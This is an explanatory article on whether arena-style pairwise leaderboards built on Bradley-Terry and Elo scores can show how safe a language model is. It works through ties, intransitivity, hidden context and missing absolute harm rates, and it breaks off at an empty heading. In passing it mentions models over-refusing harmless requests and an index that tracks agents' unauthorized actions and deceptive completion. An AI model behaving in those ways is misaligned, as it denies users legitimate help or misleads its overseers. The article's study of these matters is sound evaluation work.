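# Can arena-style pairwise rankings show how safe a language model is?

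## How votes become scores, and what a claim about safety needs

An arena-style ranking orders language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) using many votes, each comparing two answers to the same prompt. The voter sees the answers side by side, without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one score per model. The scores summarise what voters liked. Some readers also use them to judge safety, meaning how well a model refuses and how much harm its answers could do. Whether the scores support such judgements depends on how they are produced and on what it means to call a model safe.

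The best-known platform of this sort is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a project of the university research group LMSYS. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published its first leaderboard in May 2023, based on about a week of votes. The paper that describes the method, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reports around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The project later left LMSYS to become a company, LMArena, and then shortened its name to Arena. *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), from MessengerBot, a marketing blog, dates the last change to 28 January 2026 and gives 5,781,909 votes on 339 models for the text leaderboard on 11 April. That total is consistent with the "5+ million" votes Arena claimed in February.

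### From prompt to vote

A user enters a prompt of their own choosing, and two models answer. The user votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. The platform supplies no grading rubric because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, a consistent rubric is hard to set across so many people, and picking the better of two answers is easier for a voter than giving an absolute mark. The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings.

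Voters only indicate which response they prefer. They are not asked whether the response was safe, and the vote does not record the reason for their choice.

Votes pass through several filters before they reach the leaderboard. Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations in which a model's identity leaked, and they used an OpenAI moderation tool to flag unsafe content, which it found in 3% of user requests. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform has also dropped votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for questions about scientific literature that filters more strictly, checking each question for potential harm before any model receives it. Its votes therefore provide no direct evidence of how models handle dangerous requests, except for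 any that the check misses.

The mix of votes also changes over time. In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into anonymous battles, and since 12 May it has counted those votes too. These battles have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. Voters in them also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases when it fits the scores and subtracts them.

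### From votes to scores

The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each competitor one number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. If language model A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equivalently, the log-odds that A beats B (the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing) equal a − b.

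Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, estimates the scores from the votes. Zhao and colleagues code each vote as a row with +1 in the column of the model shown first, −1 in the column of the model shown second and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the scores with the lowest log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each vote's actual outcome. Guessing 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.693.

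Raw scores of this kind are small numbers around zero. Arena displays them on the Elo scale used in chess. The platform's code, as *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces it, sets a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. This amounts to multiplying each raw score by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding 1,000.

Dividing a gap of 100 displayed points by 173.7 gives a log-odds difference of 0.576, so the odds are e^0.576, or 1.78 to 1, and the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1.78/2.78 = 64%. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% win rate. Small gaps mean very little. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post announcing a change of rating method, includes a December 2023 table with Claude-2.1 at 1118 and GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 at 1112. That six-point gap gives Claude-2.1 an expected win rate of just under 51%.

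Until that post the platform had computed its ratings by the chess method proper. An Elo rating moves after every game:

new score of A = old score of A + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the prediction comes from the formula above on the 400-point scale. B's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K set to 4, a model rated 100 points above its opponent gains 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44 points if it wins and drops 2.56 points if it loses.

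The rule suits chess better than language models because chess players improve and decline, so their recent games should count more. LMSYS found that the ratings varied considerably, and no value of K both kept them stable and placed new models quickly. As a stopgap, it shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and pooled the ratings, which steadied the scores but left the confidence intervals too wide. Because the platform had the whole history of votes and most of its models did not change from week to week, it had no reason to process votes one at a time. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. LMSYS reported that both methods gave nearly the same ranking, but Bradley-Terry gave better confidence intervals.

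The scoring method assumes that each model stays fixed. LMSYS therefore split GPT-4 into its dated versions, and the March version scored 1201 against 1152 for the June one. LMSYS could not tell whether users preferred the older version or whether the users and their prompts had changed in between. It also warned that companies can alter a hosted model without notice. That matters particularly for safety, because a developer can change what a model refuses while its name on the leaderboard stays the same.

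The formula has only wins and losses, so ties need their own rule. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and Zhao and colleagues do the same by duplicating every vote and splitting the ties evenly. This pulls the two models' scores together even when a tie doesn't mean they were equally good. Some ties reflect the question more than the models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang et al., 2025) found that draws are 1.37 times as likely on very easy queries and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. The LMSYS post gives no separate rule for "both are bad" votes. On SciArena, voters chose "both are bad" in 587 of 20,832 votes and "tie" in 1,746.

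The platform also has to choose which models meet. Chiang and colleagues first concentrated votes on closely matched pairs, where the winner was least certain, and then adopted a rule that picks each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval. To keep this from biasing the scores, the fit divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, as if all pairs had met equally often. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes sampling of public models as typically uniform, with adjustments. It requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed and at least one publicly available model in every battle. Developers may test several variants of unreleased models at a time under code names. The policy keeps the reweighting, and according to it, the scores remain unbiased however the platform sets the sampling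 probabilities. That can only be true of bias from the choice of pairs, because the weights don't correct for which prompts people type or who votes.

Arena publishes each model's score with a confidence interval, a raw rank and, since November 2025, a rank spread, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. If A's interval runs from 1210 to 1230 and B's from 1200 to 1215, with C far below, then A and B both have a spread of 1 to 2. The spread reflects how much the scores could change with a different sample of votes. It does not show whether voters rewarded safe answers or punished them.

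### When one number per model is enough

A preference is transitive if putting A above B and B above C also means putting A above C. Vote results are percentages, so transitivity has to be defined for probabilities, and there are two common definitions.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 70%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the two figures, so at least 70% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong form. The model is stricter still, because it allows only one win rate for A against C. Log-odds add in the model, so the odds multiply. Here the odds are 1.5 times 2.33, or 3.5, which gives a predicted win rate of about 78%.

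If A actually beats C 65% of the time, the order A, B, C is still right, since each model beats those below it. But no three scores can reproduce win rates of 60%, 70% and 65%, so the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. If A beats C only 45% of the time, no order places every model above the ones it beats, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such a cycle in majority preference is called intransitivity.

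Pooled votes can form a cycle even when voters agree about every kind of prompt. Suppose a third of prompts ask for code, a third for essays and a third for borderline medical advice, and that everyone ranks the models A, B, C for code, B, C, A for essays, and C, A, B for medical advice. In the pooled votes, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. A Bradley-Terry fit on equal numbers of these votes gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pairing. The scores therefore don't show that C is the best of the three on borderline medical advice, which is perhaps the one fact here that bears on safety.

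Fang and colleagues note that n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, while the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters. For Arena's 339 models, this means representing 57,291 win rates with 338 parameters. Whether so few parameters can fit real votes well is an empirical question.

Squeezing votes into scores does help cope with sparsity, though, which means having few comparisons for each model, pair of models or type of prompt. Suppose A and C have each been compared with B a thousand times, but never with each other. The fit can still forecast how A would do against C from their results against B, but the forecast is only as good as the assumption that preferences are transitive. If C had been compared with neither A nor B, there would be no way to rank it against them, which is why Fang and colleagues describe a connected set of comparisons as necessary for a global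 ranking.

If 5.8 million votes were spread evenly over 57,291 pairs of models, each pair would have about 100, enough to estimate a win rate to within roughly ten percentage points either way. Only about three of those votes would be on safety-related prompts, assuming that the 3% share of flagged requests from early 2024 still held and that those conversations were included in the fit.

If models A and B are evenly matched on 97% of prompts and A wins 90% of votes on the flagged 3%, A's overall win rate is 0.97 × 50% + 0.03 × 90% = 51.2%, a lead of about eight points. This large difference in how the two models handle unsafe requests moves the leaderboard about as much as a slight edge in formatting or tone might, so a reader can't tell from the lead alone which of these produced it.

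### What a safety claim asserts

Safety can cover many behaviours. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tests 24 models on 904 scenarios, sorts 37 behaviours into six categories, and "safety" is only one of them, alongside honesty, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction by humans) and scheming. Arena also has an Alignment Index, a leaderboard separate from its text ranking. Launched on 8 October 2026, it compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which a model carried out tasks as an agent. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes it as measuring "safety and alignment" through unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. None of these three signals measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

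A claim about refusals and harmful answers has to distinguish two errors, since reducing one tends to increase the other. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, as when someone asks how to kill a stuck computer process and the model objects to the word "kill". Harmful compliance is giving substantive help with a request the model should have declined, such as working instructions for secretly tracking a former partner's phone. Either rate reported alone is easy to game, because a model can eliminate harmful compliance by refusing everything, which makes it useless, or eliminate over-refusal by refusing nothing, including harmful requests.

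The manner of a refusal is a separate matter. Two models may both decline to name a lethal dose of a drug, one in a single curt sentence and the other with an explanation and the number of a crisis line. Neither gave the dose. But a voter comparing them will probably have a preference, and quite possibly a strong one, so votes can separate two models whose rates of harmful compliance are identical. (The curt answer may also be the worse one for a person in distress, which is a reason to record manner rather than ignore it.)

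A claim about how much harm a model's answers could do also needs to weight the harms by severity. Suppose that out of 100 requests that both models should decline, A complies with ten, all for insulting jokes, while B complies with two, both for workable instructions to make a poison. B complies less often, but most people would rather have A on the open internet. The weights are a judgement that somebody has to make and defend.

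A vote does not record why the voter preferred a response. Suppose one model answers a borderline prompt, the other gives an ethical refusal (it declines on grounds of safety, law or propriety), and the voter chooses the answer. The request may have been harmless, and the voter rightly marked down an over-refusal. Or it may have been harmful, and the voter wanted the help. The leaderboard records the same data in both cases. If refusals are less likely to win than other answers, the scores reflect that drop, called the refusal penalty, whether or not the refusals were right.

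Even a ranking based only on harm could show that A is safer than B without showing that A is safe enough. If A helps with 40% of dangerous requests and B with 60%, A is safer, but hardly anyone would release either. Judging whether a model is safe enough requires a rate of harmful answers and a threshold, which depends on who will use the model and for what. Bradley-Terry scores cannot supply the rate because the formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model leaves each forecast the same. The starting value of 1,000 is a convention and doesn't correspond to any level of quality. "Both are bad" is the voting option closest to an absolute judgement, but the formula cannot represent it. Direct safety tests, which label each answer separately and report rates, are designed to support claims that a model is safe enough.

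### The inferences in between

Basing a claim about safety on a leaderboard requires up to three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

One inference is from scores to predicted win rates. If it is right, a model with a 100-point lead over another will win about 64 of their next 100 votes, and anyone can test this by fitting the scores on some votes and predicting the rest. Another inference is from scores to an order of models, in which most voters prefer the higher-scored model of any pair. This is a weaker claim, since in the example of 60, 70 and 65% the order holds even though the percentages do not fit. The order can still be wrong if voters' preferences form a cycle or if there are too few votes.

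The last inference is from either of these to safety, and more votes of the same kind cannot justify it. Suppose voters always prefer whichever model helps more on dangerous prompts. Their votes could fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the scores could predict later votes well and rank the models correctly by voter preference. On those prompts, however, the ranking would run from the model that complies most with harmful requests to the one that complies least. Conversely, scores that predict votes badly might still correlate with safety, for instance because the developers with the most money build more likeable models and also test them more carefully. That correlation would be useful to know about, but it would last only as long as those developers kept spending on both.

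## Mathematical results: what a score means when the model is wrong

A Bradley-Terry fit gives every language model a score even when no set of scores could reproduce the votes. Real votes probably never match the formula exactly, so it matters what the scores measure when they don't. Several proofs address this by assuming unlimited votes and working out which scores the fit converges to. This removes sampling noise, so more votes can't fix any errors that remain.

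### Where the fit ends up

Suppose model i wins a fixed share P(i,j) of its votes against model j, and let q(i,j) be the share of all battles in which i meets j. As votes accumulate, the average log loss approaches the sum of each pair's expected log loss, weighted by q(i,j). The fit picks the scores that minimize this sum. Part of the sum comes from the unpredictability of the votes themselves, which no scores can reduce. The rest measures how far the win rates implied by the scores are from P(i,j). The fit therefore converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real win rates, with the most weight on the pairs that met most often.

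Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, derive the condition that the limiting scores satisfy. For every model i,

sum over opponents j of q(i,j) × (P(i,j) − predicted win rate of i against j) = 0

So the scores get each model's overall number of wins right, but they can be wrong about any particular pairing, as long as the errors cancel across that model's opponents. Fang and colleagues describe a related property. Among all tables of win rates with the same average result for each competitor, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. The scores discard any other information in the votes about which model beats which.

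This is why the earlier cycle over code, essays and medical advice ended in three equal scores. In a simpler cycle, A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%, with all three pairs meeting equally often. Each model wins 70% of votes against one opponent and 30% against the other, so it wins 50% overall. Equal scores predict 50% for every pairing. For A, that prediction is 20 percentage points too low against B and 20 too high against C, so the errors cancel, and the same holds for B and C. Equal scores are the only solution, because the loss has a single minimum once the scores' common starting point is fixed.

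These scores have a log loss of 0.693, the same as predicting 50% for every comparison, while predicting with the three actual win rates would give 0.611. More votes would narrow the confidence intervals around three equal scores. A reader would take the models to be interchangeable, although A wins 70% of the time against B and 30% against C.

The scores also depend on the weighting by q. If the voters stay the same, but A and B meet in half of all battles and the other two pairs in a quarter each, the condition above puts A about 28 points above C on Arena's scale, and C about 28 points above B. Yet voters prefer C to A and B to C, both by 70 to 30. The order comes entirely from the schedule, which gave A extra battles against B, the opponent it usually beats.

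Arena's reweighting of pairs guards against this, and in the example it restores the three equal scores. But the correction works only if every pair has some chance of meeting, because reweighting can't replace missing votes. It also doesn't fix errors that don't come from the schedule. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors between near-copies of one model.

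### When the order is right anyway

Many leaderboard readers only want the order of the models. Theorem 2 of Tang, Wang and Jin shows that ranking models by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate if the platform draws the two opponents independently. Some models may appear more often than others, but a model's identity doesn't affect its chances of meeting each opponent. In symbols, q(i,j) = q(i) × q(j), with equal frequencies for all pairs as a special case.

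The proof is short. Put q(i) × q(j) into the condition above and divide by q(i). The average win rate of model i then equals

sum over j of q(j) × 1 / (1 + e^(score of j − score of i))

This function is the same for every model and increases with the score of i, so one model has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, fixed win rates, and independent pairing, but it doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. That makes it the most reassuring result of this kind. Arena's reweighting also imitates equal pairing, so the theorem describes its ranking reasonably well, at least when any two models can be paired. Someone who distrusts the formula can still read the leaderboard as ranking models by how often each beats a typical opponent on it.

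That order is right under strong stochastic transitivity, because the better of two models does at least as well against every opponent, so its average can't be lower. Weak stochastic transitivity doesn't guarantee this. A proof in Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), *Distributional Preference Learning*, includes an example in which A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60% and B beats C in 90%. A beats both other models, but its average win rate is 60% and B's is 65%, so the fit ranks B first. Removing C from the platform would move A to the top, even though A's win rate against B is unchanged.

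If C is a model that refuses often, then B ranks first because it beats refusals so consistently. B collects more of these easy wins when a platform lists more models that refuse often.

### A wrong order with narrow confidence intervals

Without independent pairing, the order can be wrong even under strong stochastic transitivity. Tang and colleagues show this with a five-player example. Each row below gives the row player's chance of beating each column player.

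| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **2** | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| **3** | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| **4** | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| **5** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and each player does at least as well against every opponent as any lower-ranked player does. Only four pairs play, all equally often: 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5. With unlimited games, the raw scores of players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0, so the fitted order is 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.

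Player 3 has played only player 5, and it wins 99% of those games, so its score is 4.60 above player 5's. Player 2 would beat player 5 just as often, but the two have never played. They are linked only through player 4, which loses to player 2 in 70% of their games and wins slightly more than half its games against player 5. Adding the log-odds along that chain puts player 2 only 0.89 above player 5. The scores therefore imply that player 3 would beat player 2 in about 98% of games, a gap of some 640 points on Arena's scale, when it would actually win 40%.

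What makes the example nasty is that the fit is perfect on every game anyone played. The four score differences reproduce the four observed win rates exactly, so holding back some of the games and predicting them would reveal nothing. (Tang and colleagues also prove a regret bound, a limit on how far Elo's forecasts can fall behind those of the best fixed scores, but it covers only the games that take place.)

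The usual confidence intervals don't reveal the error either. Tang and colleagues generated 10,000 games from this setup and followed Chatbot Arena's bootstrap procedure, drawing 10,000 games from the sample with replacement and refitting the scores, 100 times over. They fixed player 5's score at zero and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each of the others. Player 3's interval runs from 4.18 to 4.68 and player 2's from 0.72 to 1.17. By Arena's rule for rank spreads, player 3 would rank second and player 2 third, with no overlap. Each bootstrap sample contains the same four pairings as the original, so the intervals reflect chance variation in the games but none of the error in the model.

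If all pairs had played equally often, the average win rates would have been 99%, 57.5%, 50%, 30.5% and 13%, and the order would have been correct. Arena's overall ranking, with millions of votes and deliberate mixing of opponents, is much closer to that case than to one with four isolated pairs. A ranking built only from safety-related prompts would be at greater risk of a wrong order. The earlier estimate for the text leaderboard was about three flagged votes per pair on average, so many pairs would have none, and their relative positions would depend on indirect comparisons through other models.

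### Voters who want different things

So far, each pair of models has had a single win rate, regardless of who was voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data used for the fit, such as who the voter is or which standard the voter applied. In an overall arena ranking, the prompt is also hidden context, because the fit uses only the identities of the two models and the result.

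Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that each option has a utility (a number for how good it is) that depends on the context. A voter picks the option with the higher utility in their own context, or picks either with equal probability if the two are tied. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such votes orders the options by Borda count, the average probability that voters prefer an option to the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The theorem assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value.

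For models on a leaderboard, the Borda count is equivalent to the average win rate. Its weakness is that it counts how many rivals each voter ranks below an option but ignores how strongly the voter prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it therefore tends to underweight very good and very bad outcomes compared with average utility. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the minority who needed it.

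The scores put the options in the same order as their average utilities if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and if a mild technical requirement is met. That might hold for two models that differ mainly in prose style, but it seems unlikely to hold when they differ in harm. A polite refusal is worth roughly the same to most people, while instructions for making a poison may only satisfy the curiosity of most people who ask but enable one of them to cause a catastrophe.

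The case of 60, 60 and 90% came from a proof about this question. A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, B is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and C is always worth 2. Their average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The fit puts B ahead of A, even though the majority in every pairing prefers the option with the higher average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover average utility from the same votes. Two cases show why. Suppose option A is always worth 0. In the first case, B is worth 3 to half the voters and −1 to the other half, for an average of +1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half the voters and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both cases produce a 50-50 vote, so any method must give the same answer to both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. If A is a refusal and B an answer to a risky request,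 the votes are identical whether B does more good than harm or more harm than good, because they don't record how severe the harm is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the hidden context was whether raters judged helpfulness or harmlessness. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful one in the other. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss to train reward models (language models adapted to score answers) on each part and on the two combined. They then had each reward model score one safe and one harmful answer to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into complying with harmful requests.

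| Training votes | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with human raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model still preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Its overall agreement on helpfulness was nearly as high as that of the model trained only for helpfulness, so someone checking only that figure would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

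The effect didn't appear in the original dataset, however. Most of the helpfulness comparisons involved harmless requests and most of the harmlessness comparisons involved prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could learn to apply a different standard to each kind of prompt. To prevent this, the experimenters had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The new labels were also noisy, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard as they did. The 25.1% can't serve as an estimate for any leaderboard, because it comes from a dataset built to bring out the problem and concerns scores for single answers. But an overall arena ranking can't adjust its standard to the prompt even without such relabelling, because each model gets one score for all prompts.

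Their remedy was to predict a spread of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. This revealed the conflict without anyone labelling it. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the mixture. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted spread cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, without reducing agreement on helpfulness. Arena's confidence intervals don't reveal this kind of conflict, because they narrow with enough votes however much the voters disagree.

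### Two electorates with the same leaderboard

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement one ranking can conceal. Its example has six models, a to f, and two hypothetical electorates. In the divided electorate, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The mixed electorate has ten equally large groups, each with its own ranking. In both electorates, the earlier letter wins every pairing by 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives the order a, b, c, d, e, f both times.

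Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the mixed electorate, every user finds their favourite, which is a, b or c. In the divided electorate, 40% of users find their three least favourite models at the top and their favourite at the bottom. If those 40% are the people who want a cautious model, the most cautious model comes last, and the leaderboard looks the same as it would if users agreed about caution.

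Haghtalab and colleagues measure this failure with a property called local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k models on the list. In the divided electorate, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. This is more than the one-third limit for a top-three list, so the list is unstable.

They then looked for instability in a simulation based on 140,000 Arena votes. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of the 20 highest-ranked models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated artificial users whose preferences scattered around those 20 rankings. With little scatter, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable at the top four and the top five. With moderate scatter, it was unstable only at the top five. With heavy scatter, they found no instability, because no large group of users still wanted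 the same thing.

These users are hypothetical, and the proofs assume that each one has a fixed ranking of all the models and always votes by it. (The assumption is a bit less strained if a "user" stands for a person with a particular task.) The six-model example shows, without any data, that pairwise votes can hide a large minority. The simulation suggests that the differences between Arena's prompt categories are big enough to cause trouble near the top of the list, provided that people within a category mostly agree. Neither the example nor the simulation can show whether Arena's voters actually split over caution. Haghtalab and colleagues also propose a ranking method that keeps instability within a proven bound, but it has to choose each user's comparisons based on their earlier answers, so it can't run on votes that Arena has already collected.

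### Scores without a zero

Even if all these problems were solved, and voters judged only harm and always judged it correctly, the scores would still not show how harmful any model is, because only the differences between scores are meaningful.

How much this hides becomes clear with actual harm rates. Let model A give a harmful answer to a share h of prompts and model B to a share k, with the two outcomes independent of each other. Count only the prompts where exactly one answer is harmful, and let the safe answer win. A wins when only B's answer is harmful, which has probability (1 − h) × k. B wins with probability h × (1 − k). The odds in favour of A are therefore

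[k / (1 − k)] / [h / (1 − h)]

This is B's odds of causing harm divided by A's. Its logarithm is the difference between a number for A and a number for B, so the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Each score is the log-odds that the model answers safely, plus a constant that the votes can't determine.

With harm rates of 1% for A and 2% for B, the odds are 0.0198 to 0.0098, or 2.02 to 1, which is a gap of about 122 points. Harm rates of 40% and 57.4% also give odds of 2.02 to 1 and a gap of about 122 points, even though neither model is then fit for release, while both might be in the first case.

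One could try to recover the level of safety from the number of discarded ties, because two very safe models will nearly always tie, while two middling ones will tie about half the time. The results below are what 10,000 prompts would give on average.

| Harm rates of A and B | Both safe | Only B harmful | Only A harmful | Both harmful | All ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 9,702 | 198 | 98 | 2 | 9,704 |
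| 40% and 57.4% | 2,556 | 3,444 | 1,704 | 2,296 | 4,852 |
| 98% and 99% | 2 | 198 | 98 | 9,702 | 9,704 |

The tie count separates the 1% and 2% pair from the 40% and 57.4% pair, but not from the 98% and 99% pair in the bottom row. Two models that are harmful almost every time also tie almost every time. With a single tie button, harm rates of 98% and 99% produce the same numbers of wins, losses and ties as 1% and 2%.

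Better formulas for ties don't solve this problem. Davidson's 1970 model, which Bakshi and colleagues use on Arena votes, keeps ties as a third outcome and adds a parameter for how readily a pair ties. The top and bottom rows contain the same three totals, so the model would fit both with the same parameters. Arena's own practice of counting a tie as half a win loses the absolute harm rates in another way. A's share of the wins becomes one half plus half the difference between the harm rates, so rates of 1% and 2% give the same gap in scores as rates of 50% and 51%, about 3.5 points.

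Each model's harm rate can be calculated if the platform records "both safe" and "both harmful" separately. In the top row, A gave a harmful answer 98 + 2 = 100 times in 10,000, or 1%, and B did so 198 + 2 = 200 times, or 2%. This calculation adds up labels for individual answers, as a direct safety test does, and doesn't use the scores. A reference model with a known harm rate could also determine the unknown constant, but somebody would first have to measure that rate by labelling answers.

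The scores are even less informative without the assumption that the models fail independently. If the harm rates stay at 1% and 2% but A fails only on prompts where B also fails, A never loses a decided vote and the fitted gap tends to infinity. If the two never fail on the same prompt, the odds are 2 to 1 and the gap is 120 points. Counts of "both safe" and "both harmful" still recover the correct harm rates in both cases, because adding up labels doesn't require independence.

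Voters can press Arena's "both are bad" button for any pair of answers they dislike, so the number of these votes is not a count of pairs in which both answers were harmful. On a dangerous prompt, some voters could press it because both answers are harmful, and others because both are refusals.

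## Statistical tests of the Bradley-Terry model on real votes

Under the Bradley-Terry model, language model A's odds of beating C equal its odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. Enough votes between A and C will show whether this holds. Several researchers have tested Chatbot Arena's public votes in this way and found departures from the model, most of them small. But these tests pool votes on every kind of prompt, so they show little about how well Bradley-Terry fits votes on the few prompts that concern safety.

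### How a likelihood-ratio test works

A likelihood-ratio test can check Bradley-Terry by comparing how well it fits the votes with how well a larger statistical model fits them. The larger model is Bradley-Terry plus a feature, which is extra information attached to each vote. If Bradley-Terry is correct, the two language models' scores already contain everything about them that helps predict the vote, so the feature can improve the fit only by chance.

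Tang and colleagues carry out the test in five steps:

1. Swap the two models' positions in each vote with probability one half, which cancels any advantage from appearing first.
2. Split the votes at random into two equal halves.
3. Build the feature from the first half.
4. Fit Bradley-Terry to the second half twice, once with the scores alone and once with the feature as well. The feature has two parts, so it adds two coefficients.
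5. Compute Λ = 2 × (total log loss with the scores alone − total log loss with the feature).

The split is needed because a feature built from the same votes used to test it could improve the fit just by capturing their noise. Even with the split, Λ is never negative, because the larger model can always set the new coefficients to zero, so the test needs to account for how large Λ gets by chance. If Bradley-Terry is correct and there are plenty of votes, Λ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each added coefficient. It then exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2), so it exceeds 6 about 5% of the time. Λ tends to be larger when a dataset has few votes per score, so Tang and colleagues used the more cautious e^(−x/2.5), which raises the 5% threshold to about 7.5.

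### What Arena's votes show

The Arena dataset contains 1,493,621 votes on 129 models. The first test used the scores that the two compared models earned in the first half of the votes as its feature, and it did not reject Bradley-Terry.

This hardly supports Bradley-Terry, because with unlimited votes the feature would be useless however wrong Bradley-Terry was. The difference between two models' first-half scores is a difference between two per-model numbers, so the second-half scores can already express it. The only new information is the sum of the two scores. The sum is the same whichever model comes first, so after the random swapping it can't help predict which one wins.

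They then gave each model two numbers, u and v, fitted on the first half so that the log-odds of A beating B are

u(A) × v(B) − u(B) × v(A)

and used the two products as the feature. This formula can express cycles. Giving A the values (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87) reproduces the earlier cycle of 70% wins.

The test with this feature rejected Bradley-Terry, but it is unclear how strongly. Tang and colleagues report a statistic of 73.1 and a p-value of 0.001 (the probability of a Λ at least that large by chance), and at least one of these must be wrong. By their own formula, a statistic of 73.1 gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, while a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a statistic of only 17.3. Either figure would be enough to reject the model, even after allowing for the two features tried.

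The rejection doesn't show that Arena's votes contain cycles, because the same formula can express other departures. If every v is positive, the log-odds can be rewritten as

v(A) × v(B) × [u(A)/v(A) − u(B)/v(B)]

and the models then have a perfectly consistent order, by u divided by v. All that departs from Bradley-Terry is the multiplier in front, which makes some pairs' votes more lopsided than others for the same gap. A cycle requires the points (u, v) to spread right around the origin, as they do in the example.

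*Inclusion Arena* (2025), which describes a rival platform that collects votes inside real apps, uses the same formula to compare that platform with Chatbot Arena. It fits u and v to votes from both platforms, using only pairs of models with more than 2,000 comparisons. The rival's models all have v close to 1, which is nearly plain Bradley-Terry, while Chatbot Arena's are more spread out, "with potential cyclic relationships". The spread doesn't prove that there are cycles, because models with different values of v can still have a consistent order. The comparison also comes from the team behind the rival platform, who have an interest in the result.

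### Allowing for adaptive pairing

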